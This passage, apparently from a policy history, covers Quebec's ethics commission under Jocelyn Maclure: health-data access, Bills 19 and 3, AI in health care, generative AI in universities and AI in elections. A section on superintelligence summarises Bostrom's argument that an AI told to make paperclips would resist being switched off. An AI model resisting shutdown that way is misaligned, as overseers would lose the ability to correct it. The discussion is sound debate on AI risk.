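Health records already exist, and most patients never chose to make them available for research, whereas a contact-tracing app collects new data from people who choose to install it. On 17 September 2020 Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, asked the commission to study how private companies and non-profit organisations should get access to government data, especially in health. The commission adopted its opinion on 5 April 2022 and published it on 11 October. The national library lists it as Cliche, Nantel and Pelletier (2023), *Mériter et renforcer la confiance des citoyens*.

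In November 2021 the commission commented on Bill 19, a planned law on health and social services information. It welcomed separate rules for health data, since it had suggested different regimes for different kinds of information and uses in its October 2020 brief on Bill 64. But it objected that the latest draft had dropped the principle that health data should not be commercialised. The draft kept only a provision allowing judges to treat a commercial motive as an aggravating factor in sentencing.

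Consent was the hardest problem in the opinion. Researchers often find new uses for data years after a hospital collected them, and asking every patient again may be impossible. The commission accepted that some research could go ahead without explicit consent, if it served the public interest and had strong safeguards. Its 19 recommendations included these:

1. Judge applications by who funds the project, and apply stricter rules where private money is involved.
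2. Refuse access for marketing products, or for excluding people from insurance or changing their contracts.
3. Let people refuse the use of their data in any research project.
4. Have committees, not one person, authorise access.
5. Require researchers to share the benefits, including data and results that others can reuse.
6. Work with Indigenous communities on rules that secure their control over their own data.

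The first recommendation addressed a weakness in Bill 19, which sorted researchers by employer. A professor at a public hospital may also own a start-up or run a study funded by a drug company. Under the bill, that study would go through the easier route, which sorting by funding would prevent.

The commission's staff looked at benefit sharing in Newfoundland and Labrador, which had attracted genetic researchers since the 1980s because of its unusual population history. The company Newfound Genomics received provincial money and was expected to develop a test for an inherited heart condition. It closed in 2011 without delivering the test, and the province's auditor general found that the company had not kept its financial commitments. In its later brief on Bill 3, the commission asked researchers to show that the benefits they promised were realistic.

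### Bill 3 and the commission's effect on it

Bill 19 lapsed when the legislature ended in 2022. Its successor, Bill 3, was introduced on 7 December. According to the Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie, the health ministry consulted it during the drafting, and Maclure and the adviser Guillaume Pelletier met the ministry's planning staff on 11 November.

The brief *Mémoire de la Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie* (January 2023) lists Maclure and Pelletier as co-authors, so it is much better evidence of Maclure's own positions than the opinions that advisers drafted. Maclure and Pelletier supported the bill's general aim but repeated many of the opinion's recommendations. They also warned that a right to refuse means little to people who lack internet access or can't follow how their data are used.

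On 14 February 2023, after the hearings, the ministers responsible sent the cabinet their proposed amendments (Caire and Dubé, 2023, *Projet de loi n° 3*). The Assembly passed the act that April.

| What the commission asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Specify which research ethics committees can approve projects | Bill 3 already did so when introduced |
| Remove the production of statistics from the definition of research | Bill 3 already did so when introduced |
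| Restore the principle against commercialising health data | The ministers proposed a clause stating that the law was not meant to allow the sale of data, and a penalty for selling them |
| Let people refuse access to all researchers | The act kept a narrower right, aimed at researchers outside the public bodies it names |
| Sort applications by funding | The act kept the researcher's affiliation as the test |
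| Have committees authorise access | The act left the decision to the head of the organisation |
| Rule out marketing and insurance uses, require benefit-sharing, ban software suppliers from blocking data | Not among the ministers' proposed amendments |

The first two rows are the best evidence of the commission's influence. Maclure and Pelletier wrote that both changes were made in response to its comments on Bill 19. The changes are specific enough to make this plausible, though others may have asked for the same things.

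The proposed ban on sales matches the spirit of the commission's 2021 request but is narrower than the limits on commercial use it wanted, because a company can profit from research on health data without buying the data. Caire and Dubé also wrote that several groups had raised the issue. They named the CAI, the chief scientist and professional orders among those whose proposals they had drawn on, but not the commission. The list was not exhaustive. The commission reported that the CAI and the chief scientist had strongly supported its recommendations, so some of its advice may have reached the ministers through them.

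According to the commission, its recommendations were also discussed during the detailed study, a legislative committee's clause-by-clause review of the bill. However, the act did not include the main recommendations on how researchers obtain access.

The health ministry later invited the commission to help prepare regulations under the act. The invitation mattered because the bill, as Maclure and Pelletier had complained, left many rules to regulation and gave the minister wide discretion over them. Regulations could still settle practical matters such as the criteria for certifying software, but they could not easily replace the act's basic choices about who may refuse access and who decides.

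### Repairing the system before adding AI

The commission's opinion on AI in health care, published on 1 August 2023, was mostly about computers and records. In *La transformation numérique du réseau de la santé et des services sociaux* (2023), the adviser David Hughes argued that Quebec had to fix its health data and infrastructure before it could make good use of AI. Many institutions had outdated equipment, their systems often couldn't exchange information, and many of their records weren't digital.

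Developers need varied, accurate local data to train an AI system and check that it works on Quebec patients. Hospitals then need computers that can run the system and feed it current information. If one hospital records a heart attack in a doctor's free text and another uses a standard code, a program may count only the coded case, and training it on more records like these doesn't solve the problem.

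Governments and public bodies announced nearly $1.2 billion in AI subsidies for Quebec between 2016 and 2020. Hughes also cited a report from CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, that criticised the national AI strategy for favouring research over data infrastructure. The commission called many promises about AI in health speculative, but thought better digital systems would help patients with or without AI.

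Its 25 recommendations cover four areas:

| Area | Number | Main proposals |
|---|---:|---|
| Data | 7 | Digitise and index records, use standard terms and formats, and forbid suppliers to block access to data |
| Infrastructure | 9 | Connect the systems, meet security standards, give researchers enough computing power and involve users in choosing tools |
| Governance | 6 | Recruit and train specialists, manage contracts better and help staff through the change |
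| Inequality | 3 | Choose tools that patients find easy to use, improve digital skills and examine the effects of privately funded telemedicine |

The commission had already raised the problem of data blocking in its 2022 opinion and asked for a ban in its Bill 3 brief. Without a ban, a hospital that wants to change suppliers or share scans with researchers may be unable to get its own data out of its current software. The governance proposals would also reduce dependence on suppliers, since a ministry without its own specialists can't easily judge what a supplier is selling. Hughes also asked the health ministry and its institutions to carry out the earlier recommendations of the auditor general and the anti-corruption commissioner on technology contracts.

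The case for repairing data first is strongest for AI that learns from local records or has to read them in real time. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that drafts letters or summarises documents, which a clinic can start using with very little infrastructure, though the clinic still needs reliable records to check the summaries. Connecting every system could also take a hospital a long time, so the commission's proposed order works better as a guide to public spending than as a rule against using any AI before the data is repaired.

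## Generative AI, advanced AI and Maclure's public statements

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Until then, the commission had mostly studied AI systems that score, sort or predict. It then also had to consider systems that generate text, and it focused first on their use in colleges and universities.

### ChatGPT in colleges and universities

The commission published a short bulletin on ChatGPT and student assessment on 5 April 2023. On 16 May, the day after the higher education minister held a conference on AI, it set up an expert committee on generative AI with the Conseil supérieur de l'éducation (CSE), which advises the government on education. Maclure called the benefits of generative AI uncertain and the risks of harm serious in the launch announcement, *Intelligence artificielle en enseignement supérieur* (2023), from the Ministère de l'Économie, de l'Innovation et de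 l'Énergie.

Maclure said this before the committee had gathered any evidence, and its mandate was to examine benefits as well as risks. But the first half of his statement still held almost a year later, when the two bodies saw no solid evidence that generative AI worked on a large scale in higher education.

The committee had ten members, including Maclure, the CSE's president Monique Brodeur and Luc Bégin, Maclure's eventual successor. Brodeur and Maclure signed a letter sent with a questionnaire to the heads of universities and colleges and to other organisations in the sector. Briefs came from ten colleges, seven universities and nine associations and unions, two of which represented students. The general public could not take part, and the CSE and the commission acknowledged that the 26 briefs did not represent the full range of views.

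Four staff members, two from each body, wrote the report, *Intelligence artificielle générative en enseignement supérieur*, which came out in April 2024. Bégin had almost certainly taken over as chair by then, but the change probably made little difference to the contents because Bégin had been on the committee from the start. Maclure helped launch the work and took part in it, but the recommendations are those of the two bodies.

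The CSE and the commission's main test for using generative AI is "pedagogical alignment", which means that a teacher first decides what students should learn and only then whether a tool helps them learn it. A student who asks ChatGPT to write a program in an introductory programming course skips what the course is meant to teach, but may lose nothing important in a biology course where the program only draws a graph. Because the same tool can be appropriate in one course and not in another, they left the decision to individual teachers.

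| Subject | Recommendations | Main proposals |
|---|---:|---|
| Pedagogical alignment | 1–5 | Fund research on how AI affects learning; avoid uses that let students skip necessary thinking; confirm that teachers decide whether to use AI |
| Academic integrity | 6–10 | Write national guidelines on assessment; state in course plans which uses are allowed; keep teachers responsible for marking |
| Digital skills | 11–16 | Pay for training, give teachers time for it, and study whether AI widens gaps between students |
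| Quality of information | 17 | Explain the risk of false or biased answers and encourage students to check other sources |
| Other ethical issues | 18–20 | Protect personal data, develop local AI tools, and get students' consent before giving their work to an AI system |

Most of these recommendations are for the ministry and institutions to do research, consult and share what they learn. The guidelines on assessment are more concrete. The CSE and the commission suggested that copying AI text word for word without acknowledging it should count as a breach of academic integrity unless the teacher says otherwise. Students would also remain responsible for the accuracy of their work.

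The last recommendation would be hard to carry out. Under it, if a student reasonably refuses to share work with an AI tool, the teacher should offer an alternative with the same learning goals and marking criteria, and about the same amount of work for both student and teacher. A teacher with several large classes would have to design many assignments twice. The CSE and the commission did ask institutions to rebalance teachers' workloads, but without that relief many teachers might find it easier to avoid AI.

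### The Conseil de l'innovation's reflection

During the same months, Maclure took part in a much larger exercise, the Conseil de l'innovation's reflection on governing AI. It drew on nearly 250 experts, more than 420 answers to a public questionnaire and a forum of almost 1,500 people. Fifteen people led its six themes. Maclure led the theme on democracy, the environment, and arts and culture with Lyse Langlois of OBVIA, an observatory on the social effects of AI, and Sophie Fallaha of CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise on AI.

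The commission ran workshops for this group and helped write its two documents, a survey of the situation and an experts' report. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Rapport d'activités final* (2024) credits the commission's adviser François Boucher with research support and its secretary general, Nicolas Seney, with supporting the theme leaders.

The group's influence is easiest to see in the subjects of the final report. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy gave particular attention to work, democracy, culture and the environment, and three of those four were the group's subjects. On democracy, they described an attempt to use AI to cheat in a Slovak election. On culture, they included a possible benefit, using AI to distribute books better. They concluded from the whole exercise, not just the work of Maclure's group, that years of leaving AI largely unregulated had already contributed to disinformation,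 discrimination and surveillance, and that these harms could get worse.

The framework law Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy proposed would set stricter rules for systems that pose more severe risks, especially to human rights. It might, for example, give people a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system in a public or commercial service. They wanted an independent authority to apply the law, draft regulations and run a permanent forum for regulators, the AI sector and civil society, because they did not want to leave the subject to AI experts and politicians. They also asked the government to track AI's social effects, train citizens and workers, fund research into ethical AI, and use the state's adoption of AI to steer the transition.

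### Setting superintelligence aside

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy began their summary by noting that in March 2023 the Montreal AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and many others had called for a pause of at least six months in developing advanced AI. The commission had started from a very different view of the danger posed by AI.

In the 2021 opinion on AI and work, Rocheleau-Houle distinguished narrow AI, which does one fairly specific task such as playing chess or translating a document, from general AI, which could do any task a human can. A superintelligence would far exceed human abilities and might escape human control. Rocheleau-Houle accepted that this would threaten humanity's survival and that nobody could rule it out completely. But he called the chance "infime" (tiny) and argued that it should not draw attention away from AI's nearer-term effects, so the commission put narrow AI first.

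In the covering letter, Maclure called the views the commission had set aside "hyperboliques" (hyperbolic). The letter was about the effects of AI and automation in general, so Maclure may have had in mind predictions of mass unemployment as much as of superintelligence.

The opinion contains little argument for the word "tiny". For more reasons it refers readers to the article by Maclure and Saint-Pierre, which has a full section on the question. Marie-Noëlle Saint-Pierre was an adviser at the commission, and Maclure signed the article as its chair, but it is an academic article that the members never adopted. That makes it better evidence of Maclure's own view than the opinion. The argument has four steps:

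1. A scenario can be conceivable without being likely.
2. Machine learning finds correlations in large amounts of data and generalises from them. It is hard to see how this could produce fully autonomous agents that want to preserve themselves and can endanger civilisation.
3. Nothing suggests that consciousness can arise without a biological basis, or that general intelligence like ours can exist apart from a body, emotions, desires and social relationships.
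4. People who believe in the danger therefore owe the rest of us reasons to take it seriously, and they have not provided them.

Maclure and Saint-Pierre admitted that a full argument would need more space. They concluded that the danger was too improbable to be central to ethics and law, and that dwelling on it drew attention away from bias, privacy and responsibility for AI's mistakes.

The best reply comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument they summarised themselves. In his thought experiment, people tell a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible. It can't make paperclips if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, whether or not it is conscious, has feelings or cares about its own existence. If this is right, the third step is irrelevant and the second is much weaker. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than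 people at designing machines could design still better ones, so its abilities might grow very quickly. Bostrom concluded that humans have the advantage of acting first but might not get a second chance, which makes it dangerous to wait for proof.

A tiny probability may also be enough to matter. If the chance of human extinction were one in 10,000, the expected loss would still be about 800,000 lives. The commission never said how small "infime" was, so readers can't tell whether it had considered this.

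Maclure and Saint-Pierre could fairly object that this kind of multiplication can justify almost anything, because anyone can attach a made-up probability to a terrible scenario. The dispute then depends largely on what AI systems can do, and later developments have weakened the commission's reasoning on that point.

The 2021 opinion relied on two factual claims. One was that AI systems of the time could not do new tasks without retraining on other data. This was doubtful when the members adopted the opinion, because OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could do some new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions. By 2024 the commission and the CSE were describing systems that could write essays, sit exams, mark papers, produce computer code and summarise texts. In 2026 a single model can do all of these from written instructions.

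The other claim was that research concentrated on narrow AI. The leading companies now concentrate on general-purpose models, which also work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so it is no longer hard to see how machine learning could produce systems that act on their own. Some of the 2018 evidence is also out of date. Maclure and Saint-Pierre cited the AI researcher Hector Levesque, who had shown that machines could not answer questions such as whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Today's chatbots answer such questions easily.

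The commission can no longer use the limits of narrow AI as a reason to think that general AI is far away. This does not prove that a superintelligence would be dangerous, since a versatile system may still be controllable. Even if that danger were real, governments would still need to protect privacy and prevent discrimination.

In the 2018 article, Maclure and Saint-Pierre also doubted that engineers could teach machines to be ethical, because values don't come with instructions for every new situation. They argued that people apply values with common sense and practical wisdom, which no list of rules can replace. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had proposed building human values into AI to avoid disasters like the paperclip machine. If Maclure and Saint-Pierre were right that this is so difficult, a very capable AI would be harder to make safe, and the risk would be greater than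 they thought.

### The pause letter and the case for a law

After ChatGPT appeared, Maclure returned to these questions in an op-ed written with Alexis Morin-Martel, a doctoral student in philosophy at McGill. Policy Options published it in the second half of 2023 and listed Maclure as the commission's president. The two wrote that ChatGPT was automating tasks from programming to recipe suggestions, with varying success, and credited it with making the public more aware of AI's ethical and political problems.

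They thought the letter calling for a pause had a "hyperbolic tone", almost the same phrase that Maclure had used in 2021. They took no position on the pause itself, but they agreed that the letter had added to the sense of urgency and argued that governments should make regulating AI a priority.

They mainly criticized self-regulation. Major AI companies had adopted nearly 100 non-binding codes of ethics in five years, almost all with the same principles, and studies had found that such codes generally had little effect. Maclure and Morin-Martel compared AI with medicine, where law and professional rules turn the vague principle of "respect for patient autonomy" into specific duties, such as getting a patient's free and informed consent. Professional orders can discipline doctors who ignore these duties, but most people who build and sell AI systems answer to no such order. Companies can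 also use codes for "ethical laundering", improving their image and making binding laws seem unnecessary.

Maclure and Morin-Martel therefore wanted Parliament to pass Bill C-27, which included a federal law on AI, and Quebec to adopt its own law within its areas of jurisdiction. The federal bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The proposal for Quebec matches the Conseil de l'innovation's main recommendation, but it isn't independent support, since Maclure helped lead the exercise that produced that recommendation.

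The comparison with medicine explains well why principles need rules, but it is less helpful for deciding what those rules should be. Doctors and courts have had a long time to work out what informed consent requires, while an AI law has to cover many different uses of a technology that keeps changing. An authority that can draft regulations, as Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy proposed, is one way to deal with this.

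According to a profile from the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences, Maclure had served on the scientific committee of the Montreal Declaration, a set of voluntary AI principles published in 2018. By the time of the op-ed in late 2023, he was arguing that broad declarations were not enough without binding law, though he and Morin-Martel still thought that ethics should guide the law when technology changes faster than legislation. The two returned to the role of institutions in AI ethics in a 2025 academic article, after Maclure had left the commission.

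In these last months as chair, Maclure appeared often in the media and gave talks such as the one at Hydro-Québec. On 7 December 2023 he was among the experts who answered questions from the public on *L'intelligence artificielle décodée*, a live Radio-Canada special hosted by Patrice Roy. On 17 January 2024 McGill University posted an interview with him on the ethical choices raised by AI and still called him the commission's president. The university's list of his articles and interviews also includes an op-ed titled "ChatGPT, baratineur" (roughly, "ChatGPT, bullshitter").

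The notices of the television special and the interview show that journalists wanted Maclure's opinion, but they don't quote him. In the texts he signed, he was as sceptical of the most dramatic warnings in 2023 as in 2018, but he had come to put binding legislation first.

### AI, elections and public debate

The commission returned to the subject of democracy two years after Maclure left. Its members adopted *Les risques éthiques des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle pour l'intégrité électorale* (2026) on 20 March 2026 and published it in May. The advisers Kathia Légaré and François Boucher wrote it. Boucher had done research for Maclure's group at the Conseil de l'innovation and had lectured on AI and democracy in November 2023. The opinion is clearly connected to that earlier work, though more through the staff than through Maclure.

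Légaré and Boucher described how AI systems create political content, select and distribute it, and help parties aim messages at particular people. They derived nine risks from these functions, including faked videos of candidates, false information about how to vote, mass surveillance and floods of artificial submissions to public consultations. They also noted that companies had put these systems on the market before they were mature and without adequate controls.

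The commission made 21 recommendations. Suppose someone posts a faked video of a candidate three days before a vote. Quebec created penalties for some deceptive election content in 2025, but the commission warned that they do not get such videos taken down quickly. It therefore wanted a legal procedure for removing them during the campaign. It also recommended that:

- the chief electoral officer should be able to order people to stop spreading false claims about the voting process;
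- parties should label realistic AI-made content and list all their political messages in a public register, with the audience each one targeted;
- parties should follow the same privacy rules as other private organisations;
- the justice ministry should add a specific regime for AI systems to an existing law on information technology.

The last of these suggests that Quebec had still not passed the framework law that the Conseil de l'innovation had proposed in early 2024.

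The commission also wanted the province's ethics commissioner and Élections Québec, which runs elections, to guide the parties in writing a voluntary code of conduct. On 24 August 2026, four major parties signed up to a code, according to IVADO's *Quatre partis politiques majeurs au Québec adhèrent au Code de bonne conduite* (2026). But the commission can't take credit for it, because IVADO and CEIMIA had published their draft, *Proposition de code de bonne conduite pour l'utilisation de l'IA* (2025), in October 2025. Under that draft, parties would get people's consent before using their personal information to target them with AI, let recipients find out in general terms why they received a message, and disclose their use of foreign AI suppliers. Maclure and Morin-Martel had considered this kind of voluntary measure too weak on its own, but the commission combined its proposed code with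 binding rules.

Quebec voted in October 2026, five months after the opinion came out. Pieuvre's *L'IA et les élections* (2026) reports that AI-made content did not have the effect people might have feared. That is reassuring about faked videos and false stories, but less so about surveillance or the splitting of voters into separate audiences, which can do damage even if no single fake attracts attention.
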